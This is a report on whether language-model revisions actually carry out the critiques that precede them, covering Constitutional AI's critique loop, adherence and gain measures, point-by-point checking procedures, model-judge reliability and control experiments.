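# Whether language model revisions act on the critiques that precede them

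## How a model critiques and revises its own answer

Critique and revision is a technique for improving a language model's answers. The model answers a question, receives a critique that identifies faults in the answer, and then answers again with the critique in its prompt. Often the same model writes the critique. Some developers run this process while people are using the system and show them only the final version. Others run it in bulk beforehand and train a model on the revised answers, so that it learns to give better answers on the first try.

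*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, divides the loop into initial response, feedback and refinement. This report calls these the draft, the critique and the revision. The critique identifies faults in the draft and may include suggested fixes, and the revision replaces the draft. The critic writes the critique, the reviser writes the revision, and each separate change proposed in a critique is a request. The survey also describes a shorter route, which this report calls direct revision, in which the model rewrites its draft without written feedback.

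Nothing in the loop forces a revision to follow its critique. The model generates the revision from its entire prompt, and the critique is only part of that prompt. A revision can be better because the model fixed the problems identified in the critique, or because it had a second try at the question.

### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

A much-copied version of the loop comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant that declines to help with harmful requests and explains why, without collecting human labels of which answers are harmful. In place of the labels they wrote a short list of rules, which they called a constitution. Each rule is a principle. Their training has two stages, and the critiques and revisions all belong to the first, the supervised stage. (In the second,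 a model compares pairs of answers and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards the preferred kind.)

The supervised stage starts from a harmful prompt. People wrote 42,496 of these during red teaming, the practice of trying to get a model to produce harmful output, and a language model generated another 140,335 similar ones. The prompt goes to a model whose earlier training rewarded only helpfulness, so its draft answer is usually harmful. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an invented app for doing so.

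Next, the pipeline adds a fixed critique request to the end of the conversation, with an instruction to identify specific ways in which the model's last response is harmful, unethical, illegal and so on. The model writes a critique saying that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The pipeline then adds a fixed revision request, with an instruction to rewrite the response. The revision advises strongly against the hacking and mentions the invasion of privacy and the possible legal trouble. Each step is added to the same text, so the model's input for the revision includes the harmful prompt, the draft and the critique.

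The pipeline then replaces the draft with the revision. The prompt keeps the same form, so the loop can run again. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each prompt. Each round draws a principle at random from a list of sixteen. For this stage, a principle is a pair of texts, one requesting a critique and the other a revision. One pair focuses on gender bias, for example, another on criminal advice, and another on suitability for young children. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so Bai and colleagues put a few worked examples at the start of the prompt, a method known as few-shot prompting.

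The last step is fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples. Bai and colleagues took a model that had so far learned only to predict text and trained it on the harmful prompts paired with their revisions, leaving out the drafts and critiques. They used four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, or about 731,000 in total. The paper's overview mentions only the final revisions, but its description of the method includes those from every round. To keep the model useful, they also included ordinary helpful answers, two for each of 135,296 harmless prompts.

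*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) runs the same loop without training. One model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it for up to four rounds, stopping earlier if its feedback indicates that it can. The last version is the output.

### What the revision request asks for

None of the sixteen revision requests in *Constitutional AI* mentions the critique. Bai and colleagues describe the step as revising the response "in light of the critique", but the requests given to the model state goals for the new response. In the wifi example, the goal is to "remove any and all harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Other goals are to make the response more suitable for children or closer to what a caring friend or therapist would say.

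So a reviser could succeed without using the critique. In the wifi case, it has an instruction to remove illegal content and a draft that recommends a hacking app, which is enough for a capable model to write a refusal. A less harmful revision is therefore weak evidence that the model used the critique. Bai and colleagues also tried revising directly, without a critique, and for large models the difference in harmlessness was hardly noticeable.

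Four of the sixteen critique requests are for the strongest argument the model can give that its response was at fault or could be better. A model given such a request will produce some criticism even when the draft is fine. Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, while the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. This could happen if the model followed the revision request, or if it used the sensible parts of the critique and ignored the rest. Reading samples is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

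The worked examples at the front of the prompt are revealing too, because they show the model what following a critique looks like. There are five:

- In two, the draft is already sound, the critique finds no fault, and the revision repeats the draft word for word.
- In one, about the orbit of Mercury, the revision carries out every point of a rather detailed critique.
- In the other two, the revision leaves a request undone.

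One of those last two examples concerns a person who wants to burn down a house for the insurance. The critique identifies three faults in the draft: it suggests methods, mentions only as an afterthought that arson is a crime, and leaves out the physical dangers. The revision apologises, drops the methods and advises against arson because it is a serious crime, but it doesn't mention the physical dangers. In the other example, on sexual consent, the critique calls for a statement that children are too young to consent, and the revision doesn't include one. A model that closely imitated these examples would not fully act on its critiques. The paper reports no test of whether the examples had that effect.

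Later pipelines differ in how closely they tie the revision to the critique. *Statutory AI* (2026) uses articles of a penal code as its principles, selected by hand for each category of harm. The model criticises its answer using the relevant articles and then revises it to contain nothing harmful or unlawful, so the reviser again has the goal as well as the critique. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) ties the revision to the critique much more closely. Its critic has to return a list of required changes, and the prompt tells the reviser to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique below". But the prompt also asks for a short, clear answer that refuses unsafe requests, so a reviser could still remove the harm without using the list.

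### Following a critique and improving the answer

Symbols help separate these possibilities. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) writes one pass through the loop as four texts: the prompt x, the draft y₀, the critique c and the revision y₁. With this notation, we can distinguish three measurements.

Adherence is how fully y₁ carries out the requests in c. A judge needs both the draft and the revision to assess adherence, since a request that the draft already met requires no change. Kim and colleagues give a judge model all four texts and tell it to ignore general quality, because a revision can follow its critique well and still be a poor answer.

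Gain is the quality score of the revision minus that of the draft:

gain = S(y₁) − S(y₀)

Here S is whatever scores the answers, such as a benchmark's grader or a panel of people. The formula does not include the critique c, so an improvement counts the same whatever caused it, even if the cause was simply making a second attempt.

Targeted improvement is improvement in the respect that the critique named. Suppose a critique of a short story asks for a less abrupt ending. If the reviser leaves the ending alone and cuts a dull paragraph from the middle, there is gain but no adherence and no targeted improvement. If the reviser adds two clumsy pages at the end, there is adherence, at least in form, but no targeted improvement. If the reviser writes a good new ending that contradicts the opening chapter, there is targeted improvement, but the gain may be negative. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026)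 found something similar to this last case in *Seq@K*. They gave models feedback after each failed attempt at a task, and many revisions satisfied all of the feedback but still failed, because a revision could break a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

If adherence and gain are each reduced to yes or no, there are four combinations:

- Followed, and better. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, the critique of a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a slow loop suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision uses the formula.
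- Followed, and not better. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a critic rejects the correct answer to a geometry problem on faulty grounds, and the reviser obediently changes 17 to 7.
- Not followed, and better. In the arson example, the critique asks for a warning about physical danger; the revision has no such warning, but it no longer explains how to start the fire.
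- Not followed, and not better. In a task from Yen and colleagues, a side-hustle adviser should have declined an off-topic question about painting, and after feedback to that effect GPT-5.2 kept answering it and merely recommended a different side hustle.

An operator who records only scores cannot distinguish the first combination from the third, or the second from the fourth, even though the remedies differ. If the reviser changed 17 to 7 because it followed the critique, the critic needs work, and a reviser that follows critiques more closely will do more damage. The side-hustle adviser, by contrast, received correct feedback and did not act on it. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about successful revisions, writing that "a capable actor may improve without following the feedback" ("actor" is their word for the reviser).

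The arson case also shows why it is better to ask whether a reviser followed each request than whether it followed the critique as a whole. That revision carried out two requests and left a third undone, so it belongs in the third row only with respect to the warning. Such partial revisions are common. When Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort 842 revisions, 289 (34%) fell in a middle group that had dealt with some but not all of the feedback.

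### Four rounds on one question

Bai and colleagues print one full run of their loop in an appendix. The question is how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's draft gives tips such as picking small items and going when the store is busy.

The first critique is mostly right. Its objections are that the draft gives practical advice on a crime and encourages stealing, and that the choice of cheap items can harm lower-income communities and store employees. The revision removes all these faults by replacing the advice with a statement that stealing is unethical and illegal, and a suggestion to try assistance programs or food banks. It counts as following the critique and as better than the draft. But the critique contains no request to suggest food banks, and a model given only the revision request might well have written the same thing.

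In the second round, the revision becomes the new draft, and the critique requests no changes. The model writes that the response is "perfect here" and lists its merits. In the worked examples, the answer stays the same after a critique of this kind, but here the model changes "against the law" to "illegal" and adds a few words about the cost of groceries to the sentence about food banks. These edits are trivial, but they cannot have come from the critique. The loop calls for a rewrite in every round, whatever the critique contains. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) has a separate step that could prevent this. The model first writes a single word, REVISE or KEEP, and the prompt for a critique and a revision is for answers marked REVISE.

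The third critique credits the answer with calling theft wrong and offering alternatives. It then recommends mentioning that theft is illegal, mentioning its harmful effects on society, and giving a stronger warning. The answer already met the first request, since it opens with "Stealing is unethical and illegal". The new revision begins "Theft is illegal and unethical", adds that theft harms others and oneself, and ends by asking the person not to commit a crime. Someone who checked only whether the revision mentions illegality would count the first request as carried out, but the revision only rewords the draft on that point. It does act on the other two requests, though harm "to others and yourself" only loosely matches harm to society.

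In the fourth critique, by contrast, the model writes that frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children, and that the answer should simply have called stealing wrong and pointed to assistance programs. Nothing in the question suggests that a child is asking it. Bai and colleagues do not list which principle each round drew, but one of the sixteen is about whether a response contains anything inappropriate for young children, and a random draw of that principle would explain the sudden change of audience. The revision follows the critique and removes every reference to the law, including the one that the previous critique had asked for. It also drops the sentence that advised the person against theft, though no critique had asked for that, and closes with a general line about acting ethically and respectfully.

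The revision in this last round follows its critique closely, but it is doubtful that the answer improved. The fourth revision may be the best of the set for a child, but the third is more direct and informative for an adult who might be about to shoplift. Two consecutive critiques contained opposite requests about the same fact, and the reviser followed both, so a final answer can depend on the order of the principles.

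A single printed run cannot show how often such things happen. Bai and colleagues report that across their samples, as in this run, the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements. On a larger set of red-team prompts, a preference model (a model that scores answers, here trained on human comparisons) gave higher average harmlessness scores after each revision. Bai and colleagues caution that these scores become less reliable at the high end. The average can also rise steadily even when some individual revisions go as the second and fourth did here.

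### The critique as a record

Bai and colleagues kept the critique step for their main results, although their large models gained little from it, because it "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process". A person can read a critique to see in ordinary language why an answer changed, but only if the critique gives the actual reason. Anyone who read the grocery-store critiques as a log of the edits would wrongly conclude both that the second round left the answer unchanged and that the third added the point about illegality.

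The fine-tuned model learns from the revisions. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeats the procedure with the much smaller Llama 3-8B and trains it on the original questions paired with the final revised responses. *Beyond Preferences* also trains on the prompt and the revised answer. A sound objection in a critique therefore affects this training only if the reviser acted on it, while changes that no critique asked for still enter the data. If the grocery-store question had been one of the training prompts, the model would have learned from three answers that call theft illegal and a fourth that leaves the law out, but not from the remark about young children that caused the difference.

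## Checking a revision against its critique point by point

The grocery-store run is short enough to check by eye. With hundreds of revisions, a reader (or a model doing the reader's job) needs a fixed procedure. Published studies between them supply one with four steps:

1. Split the critique into separate requests.
2. Mark each request as carried out, partly carried out or ignored.
3. Compare the draft with the revision, and trace every edit to a request or to none.
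4. Check that the revision still meets the requirements that the draft met.

### Requests and marks

Most critiques combine several complaints. In their study of revisions, Yen and colleagues first had a language model list each change that the feedback requested and label it valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid. A request is invalid if, for instance, it comes from a test that contradicts the task. They dropped invalid requests before scoring, so a reviser isn't penalized for leaving a correct passage alone. That makes sense for judging whether a revision was useful, but a measure of adherence should count invalid requests, because a reviser that carries out a bad request is still following its critique.

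A revision is easier to check if each request is listed with the condition that would resolve it. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI-written reviews of scientific papers. For each concern, it records the alleged failure, its place in the paper and the condition that would resolve it. A missing proof of a lemma and a missing convergence-rate analysis count as two concerns, even if both are about the same theorem, because an author could fix one and leave the other open. If a critique says only that an answer "lacks depth", readers have to supply the condition themselves, and two readers may supply different ones.

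Yen and colleagues' annotator marks each request yes, partly or no, and has to quote words from the revision as evidence. It also marks a request yes when the earlier attempt already met it and the new one still does. An operator who wants to know what the reviser did should mark those requests "already met" and leave them out of the score. Otherwise the third grocery-store revision gets credit for calling theft illegal, which its draft had already done in its opening words.

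### Where each edit came from

A program can list the differences between two texts, but someone has to decide what each difference was for. An expert did this for *ARIES* (2023), a collection of the edits that scientists made to their papers after peer review, by picking out the edits that responded to each reviewer comment. A second annotator repeated the work on 25 comments, and the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.8 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Comments that led to changes in the text led to 2.1 edits each on average, so there will normally be more edits than requests. The expert had some help, because the scientists often said in their replies to reviewers where they had made each change.

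An edit can trace to a request that doesn't mention it. If a user moves a flight to Tuesday, the hotel booking may have to move too. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tests whether models make such edits in structured documents such as travel itineraries, invoices and project schedules. Each document has a request for one local change and a human-checked list of all the edits that follow from it. Six models, given the document and the conversation behind it, made exactly the right set of edits in a single pass in 68.3% to 93% of cases. For most of the methods in the study, the most common error was to miss a necessary edit. A checker should therefore trace the hotel change to the flight request, and treat the request as not fully met if that change is missing. Kikuta's annotators could also mark an element as optional if changing it and leaving it were both reasonable, and the same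 label is useful here.

That leaves the edits with no request behind them. In code repair it is possible to measure these quite precisely. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python solutions. Since they planted the bugs themselves, they know the smallest repair and can subtract it:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the buggy code, M is the model's repair and G is the smallest repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Tokens are keywords, names and symbols. An excess above zero means that the model changed more than was necessary to fix the bug. In one case, changing one line fixes the bug and passes all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and resampling that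 were not needed to pass any of the tests.

The measure matches programmers' judgments. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs, and in 96.9% of the pairs they could decide, most of them thought the repair with the lower excess was more faithful to the original. But when Zhu and colleagues audited 100 repairs with a high excess, only 82.3% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits, and the others were valid alternative fixes. An untraced edit is therefore a reason to look more closely, and it may be harmless.

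Tracing a prose revision back to its critique takes judgement, because there is no minimal correction to compare it against. For *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) had people write 1,000 critiques and revisions as training data. They instructed the writers to include every point from the critique in the revision and change nothing else. The paper's printed example is an answer to why hydrogen peroxide comes in coloured bottles, and the critique suggests saying more about the importance of proper storage. The revision also mentions that people use the chemical as a disinfectant, an antiseptic and a bleach. A strict reader would call that an unrequested addition, while a lenient one would accept it as the reason storage matters.

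### What the draft already got right

A critique mostly lists faults, so the last step needs a list of requirements from another source, such as the prompt, a grading rubric or a set of tests. *RefineBench* (2025) has a model mark every item on a fixed checklist yes or no each time an answer changes. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of AI agents that research and write long reports, calculates a "break rate" from the criteria that a report's first version met and its second version fails.

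A requirement shouldn't count as broken if the critique asked for the change. The fourth grocery-store revision, for example, dropped the law because its critique said to. Yen and colleagues count a criterion as broken only if no request refers to it. The same grader should also assess both versions in the same way. In one run they describe, a requirement about labels passed on the fourth attempt partly because the grader had become more lenient.

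### How revisions fail

The most basic failure is resubmitting the same answer. In one Python task from Yen and colleagues, the tests call a function named `any_account_below_zero`, a name the model can learn only from the feedback because the task description never mentions it. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code in its first three attempts. In its fourth, it noted the mismatch but attributed it to a copy-paste error in the task and kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same feedback, renamed its function and passed on the second attempt.

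On the study's two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were exact copies of the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. These are the most reliable numbers in this area because they require only a plain text comparison. The comparison should cover all earlier attempts, or it will miss cases like Qwen's return to its first answer. It should also ignore what the model writes about its code, since Qwen's fourth attempt described the problem correctly without fixing it.

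Some revisions change something the critique never questioned. In the case of the side-hustle adviser that would not decline the question about painting, GPT-5.2 switched from live event painting to pet portraits and then to painting commissions, and failed the same criterion on all five attempts. With the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

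A model can also edit the right passage without making the change the critique asked for. DeepSeek V4 Pro, playing a strength coach for women, correctly refused to write a plan for a user on a men's netball team. The critique called for the refusal to explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek reworded the refusal in every revision but always gave the netball team as the reason.

Partial compliance is easier to overlook because the revision has changed something relevant. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave their annotators the example of a user who asks for a shorter answer and an added Spanish translation but gets only one of them.

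The last failure is a mended fault that breaks something else. In another task from Yen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reviews a podcast package under 18 numbered requirements, and a second copy of the model criticises each review. The requirements that it failed changed as follows:

| Attempt | Requirements failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 |
| 3 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

Requirement 4 is to flag damaging generalisations about groups of people, and requirement 11 is to avoid trying to fix content that raises serious ethical concerns. The fifth attempt finally dealt with the generalisations, but it proposed rewrites where the grader expected the model to escalate the matter, so requirement 11 failed again after passing in the previous two attempts. The number of failures alone would suggest steady progress, from four to one, but the run never passed.

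### An invented example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A housing association asks a model for a notice to tenants about a water shut-off. The notice has to be in plain English, fit on one page and give the emergency phone number. The draft meets all three requirements. The critique makes four requests:

| Request | Mark | Credit | Edits that trace to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the date and hours of the shut-off | Carried out | 1 | Date in the heading; hours in the first sentence; date again in the closing reminder |
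| State which flats lose water | Carried out | 1 | List of flats; "all residents" becomes "residents of these flats" |
| Tell tenants to fill containers and switch off boilers | Partly | 0.5 | Sentence about containers |
| Cut the paragraph on the history of the pipes | Ignored | 0 | None |

Adherence is 2.5/4. The revision contains ten edits, and six of them come from the critique, including two that only keep the rest of the notice consistent. The other four are a warmer greeting, an apology, "temporarily suspend" in place of "shut off", and "contact the office" in place of the emergency phone number. Removing the phone number breaks a requirement that the draft met.

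The half credit and the denominator are both conventions. A stricter reader would count the containers and the boilers as two requests, which gives 3/5, so the list of requests is worth keeping along with the fraction.

Combining the three results into one score would hide important failures. Averaging 2.5/4, 6/10 and the two requirements out of three that survived gives about 0.63, which suggests a middling revision. The association couldn't tell from that score that a tenant with a burst pipe no longer has anyone to ring. Changing the weights doesn't help much. A reviser that returned the draft untouched would score 0/4, but it would have made no unrequested edits and broken nothing, so a formula that rewards restraint would give it credit for doing nothing. (Its share of traced edits would be 0/0, which is another reason to record counts.) A reviser that rewrote the draft from scratch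 might score 4/4 and lose all three requirements.

The three results also need different repairs. The operator can send just the request for the missing boiler advice back to the reviser. An instruction to preserve the original may reduce the stray edits. When Zhu and colleagues told models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. Neither step would reliably catch the lost phone number. To catch it, someone has to check the revision against the original requirements before accepting it.

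If an operator must either accept or reject a revision, requiring it to meet several conditions is safer than averaging its scores. *RINI* (2026), a study of revised research proposals, counts a repair as successful only if it resolves a substantive problem, adds no new error and keeps the useful content. Annotators also rate each condition separately, which records why a repair failed.

### 842 revisions

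The largest use of a procedure like this one is in a study by Yen and colleagues, published in October 2026. They took recorded runs from four benchmarks: AdvancedIF, which tests whether a model can follow complicated instructions; CLBench DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge; and two sets of Python problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was the annotator.

Of 842 revisions, 186 (22%) were unhelpful, meaning that they satisfied none of the outstanding requests. Another 289 (34%) addressed some of the feedback, and 367 (44%) addressed all of it. "Some" covers any revision that at least partly satisfied one request but did not fully satisfy every one. These figures exclude another 131 revisions, about one in eight of those the model annotated, because their feedback contained no valid request, so no reviser could have done well by following it.

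Unhelpful revisions almost never passed on the next attempt, and revisions that addressed some of the feedback did better. But many that addressed all of it still failed. Yen and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of breakage seen in the podcast task. It happened mostly in AdvancedIF and DKR, where an attempt has to meet many criteria at once, and less in coding.

Even rare breakage can do this. In the DKR runs whose critic could see the grading rubric, the best later attempt failed only 2.1% of the criteria that the first attempt had met. But if a draft meets 15 criteria and each has an independent 2.1% chance of breaking, the chance of losing at least one is about 27%. The 2.1% figure comes from each run's best later attempt, so an ordinary revision may well break more.

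Part of the gap could arise because, outside coding, one model judged whether a revision satisfied the feedback and a different model judged whether the attempt passed, and the two could read the same request differently. Yen and colleagues add that their counts of broken criteria may be slightly too high, because the annotator didn't always connect a request to the criterion it came from.

### An annotator that grew out of 14 cases

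Yen and colleagues first looked by hand for revisions that change something but still ignore the feedback, because these are harder to find by program than exact copies. They read 115 attempts on 14 tasks, starting from cases they had happened to notice during the study. They developed the annotation prompt from these 14 tasks and 11 others chosen at random. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each used it to label 68 revisions, and Yen and colleagues revised the prompt where the two models disagreed. They then froze the prompt and ran it on 102 other tasks.

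The set-up has sensible safeguards. The annotator did not see which model had written a revision or whether it had passed, so it could not favour a model by name or call a revision helpful because the score went up. All 2,029 of the quotations that it gave as evidence really do occur in the revisions. (That shows that the annotator didn't make up its evidence. It doesn't show that the quoted words satisfied the request.)

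The hand-picked starting point leaves more doubt because researchers tend to notice blatant cases, like the pet portraits. A prompt built around such cases may detect blatant failures well but be less reliable when a revision only partly answers a subtle objection. The 11 random tasks reduce this problem, but they are few for four benchmarks.

Claude Sonnet relabelled 165 of the revisions and put 80% of them in the same category as Opus, with a kappa of 0.73 overall but only 0.53 on DKR. Both annotators come from the same company, and the prompt had already been revised once to address their disagreements, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. A third pass by Opus over the disputed cases left the conclusions unchanged. No person labelled any of the revisions, and three of the models under study were Claude models. It seems safe to conclude that a substantial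 share of revisions ignore their feedback and that a larger share follow it only in part. It is much less certain whether the share that ignores it is 22%, 15% or 30%.

### Scoring adherence with one number

Jin and colleagues have ChatGPT rate a revision's adherence to its critique from 1 to 5. To get a high rating, the revision must resolve the issues in the critique and follow all its instructions. The test set contains 551 faulty answers that GPT-4 was asked to write. For each answer, ChatGPT turned the same underlying feedback into a detailed critique and a coarse one. For an answer about the causes of the First World War, the detailed critique names militarism and the arms race as missing, while the coarse one says only that a significant cause is missing.

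Jin and colleagues tested two versions of the open model Falcon-40B that they had trained to critique and revise, along with ChatGPT itself. The last row gives the score when the reviser saw only the coarse critique and the judge compared its revision with the detailed one:

| Critique | Falcon-D-CnR | Falcon-I-CnR | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 4.86 | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| Coarse | 4.85 | 4.94 | 4.97 |
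| Coarse for the reviser, detailed for the judge | 4.77 | 4.89 | 4.94 |

Every score is close to the maximum. Jin and colleagues conclude that revising works well and that future effort should go into better critiques. They take the last row to show that the revisers cope with vague critiques, which is plausible because a model told that a major cause of the war is missing may well think of the arms race by itself. But the row also shows that a revision can score 4.9 for adherence to a critique the reviser never saw. The scale measures whether the revision matches the critique, which doesn't establish that the critique caused the match. A lenient judge would also produce the same table, and ChatGPT wrote the critiques, judged the revisions and was one of the revisers.

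A revision can also score well on this scale by following an incorrect critique. In another example from the test set, the draft describes photosynthesis as turning six molecules of carbon dioxide and six of water into one of glucose and six of oxygen. That is the usual net equation, and it balances. The detailed critique calls it an error and says there should be twelve molecules of water. A revision that changed only that number would deserve full marks for adherence, but its equation would no longer balance.

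Counting the requests that a revision fulfills avoids some of this compression. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) separately counts the revisions that incorporated at least one point of the feedback, more than one point, and all of the points. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) uses a manual reading of 50 revisions to calculate the percentage of points each one incorporated. Neither measure covers edits that the feedback didn't request.

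The human labels in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' guidelines are more descriptive. An annotator answers yes or no to whether a revision addressed the feedback, and the guidelines list four grounds for a no:

- Ignored: the revision does nothing about the feedback.
- Partial compliance: it does only some of what the user asked for.
- Superficial fix: it announces a change that it has not made.
- Regression: it makes the change but severely damages something else.

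A reader can point to all four of these reasons in the text, and they correspond closely to the failures above. But each is recorded only as a "no", so the invented notice about the water would get the same "no" as a copy of its draft. An operator who uses these labels should record the reason as well as the verdict.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' model judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a score from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the revision partially implements the feedback and 5 means that it does so fully "without degrading quality". A revision can therefore lose marks for a fault unrelated to the feedback. Kim and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore general quality, which keeps it separate from whether the revision implements the feedback.

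If a request has only one correct result, no judge is needed to check the revision. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked models to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence that contained up to ten. They counted only exact matches with the correct sentence, so a missed word or an unrequested edit meant failure. The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1.2%. Those models are long out of date, but the test is still an easy way to check whether a model can make the requested change and no other.

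### Model judges and human readers

Few studies have checked model judges of adherence against human judgments, and their results disagree. Jin and colleagues report no such check for their 1 to 5 scale. Scheurer and colleagues provide an early, indirect one. They asked a model whether a new summary incorporated the feedback, scored each of five revisions by the probability of a yes, and selected the highest-scoring one. People ranked the selected revision above a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With individual wordings of the question, the figure ranged from 50% to 58%.

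Later judges do better under favourable conditions. For *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, two authors reviewed 30 criteria that the judge had scored as met in the first report and broken in the second. They agreed with the judge at least 95% of the time on each version, which shows that the judge raises few false alarms. But the sample contains only breaks that the judge had reported, so it cannot show how many broken criteria the judge missed.

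Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on two kinds of data. In the synthetic data, a model had planted one known error in a good answer, and the judge saw feedback that explained how to fix it. Across 94 of these cases, the judge and the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The other data came from real conversations, with feedback in users' own words. Across 63 of those cases, kappa was 0.24, which is not far above chance.

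The drop could have several causes. A user who writes only "that is incorrect" hasn't said what would satisfy the request, so the judge has to guess what a correct answer would be. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat their scores on real conversations as an approximation for this reason. Kappa also tends to fall when nearly all cases get the same label. And the task may have been as hard for the two human annotators as for the judge, since the paper doesn't report how well they agreed with each other. In any case, good performance on planted errors is weak evidence of how a judge will do on ordinary critiques. An operator should have people label a sample from the pipeline itself, including vague critiques.

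Human labels have a limit too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, reported that they could not rule out regressions in a revision because the answers covered so many fields in such detail. Their positive labels are therefore better evidence that a revision made the requested change than that it made nothing else worse.

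## Testing whether the content of the critique made the difference

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often a revision matches feedback that the reviser was not given. They took 500 good answers and made four copies of each, planting one error per copy. Gemini 3 Flash revised every copy twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. A judge model then checked whether each revision addressed the feedback. It found that 95.6% of the revisions written with the feedback did, compared with 86.3% of those written without it.

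An operator who had only the first figure would give the feedback far too much credit. The model would have fixed most of these errors anyway, and the feedback raised the rate by about 9 percentage points. It mattered more for a weaker reviser, Qwen3-8B, which fixed 80.8% of the errors with feedback and 49.2% without. (Those figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 77.9% and 42.7%, a similar gap.)

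To find out whether a critique's content mattered, then, an operator needs revisions made without that content. For a single request r, the quantity to estimate is

effect of r = P(edit | critique with r) − P(edit | critique without r)

where P is the share of revisions containing the edit that r asks for. In the Gemini example this is 95.6% − 86.3%. The same subtraction works for gain. What the comparison can show depends on what the reviser gets in place of the real critique.

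### Five controls

| Control | What the reviser receives | What it rules out, if the real critique still does better |
|---|---|---|
| Independent retry | The question alone | The luck of a second sample |
| Direct revision | The question, the draft and an instruction to improve it | The benefit of rereading and rewriting a draft |
| Generic critique | The same, plus vague criticism that would fit any draft | The effect of having some criticism in the prompt |
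| Shuffled critique | The same, plus a real critique of a different draft | The critic's style, level of detail and stock advice |
| Altered critique | The real critique with one request changed | Edits that the reviser would have made whatever the critique asked for |

The controls run from weakest to strongest, and the right one depends on what the result will be used to decide. Comparing critique and revision with direct revision that uses the same amount of compute tests whether the critique step is worth including. Reading critiques as an explanation of the edits requires the control that alters the critique, because only that control connects a particular request to a particular change.

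The two sides of the comparison should differ only in the critique. *DeFAb* (2026) sets out a clean design for a planned study of models that propose scientific hypotheses. Both sides get a first proposal and one revision, but only one side gets a verifier's account of what the first proposal implies. Both have the same limits on calls and output, the same style of prompt and the same rule for choosing the final answer. Many reports of successful revision fail this standard because they compare the revision with the draft, which gives one side two attempts and the other only one.

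Yen and colleagues give a reason to run the control rather than estimate the value of a second attempt from how much a model usually gains by resampling. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, they measured how much four extra attempts added when the attempts were independent and when each followed feedback on the last. The correlation between the two gains was −0.08, so a model that gains a lot from independent attempts may gain little from feedback, or the reverse.

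### Revising without a critique

The early studies mostly used direct revision as their control. In a section headed "Are Critiques Necessary?", Bai and colleagues had models of several sizes revise harmful answers with and without a critique, then scored the revisions for harmlessness with a preference model. Revisions with a critique scored better for small models. For large models, the text reports no noticeable difference, while the caption under the graph describes the critiqued revisions as "always slightly better". These can both be true if the two curves nearly touch, but the paper's introduction states without qualification that critiques improve harmlessness, so someone who read only that would expect a bigger effect.

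This result is weak evidence about whether the large models used their critiques. The preference model is less reliable at high scores, so its scores could have failed to reflect a small real difference. No one measured whether the revisions followed the critiques, so the similar scores could also mean that the large models did not use their critiques, or that the critiques repeated instructions already in the revision request.

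Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI ran a similar comparison on a different task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained models on human examples of summarising one aspect of a text, criticising such a summary, and revising it with or without a critique. In one example, the source is a story about a king called Steve, and the draft summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

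Larger models improved on the draft both when they revised it directly and when they revised it with a critique. Compared with direct revision, a single sampled critique had no clear advantage, but the best of several critiques appeared to produce better revisions. The model chose the best one by scoring how likely a human was to call each critique valid and helpful, which it had learned to predict from human labels.

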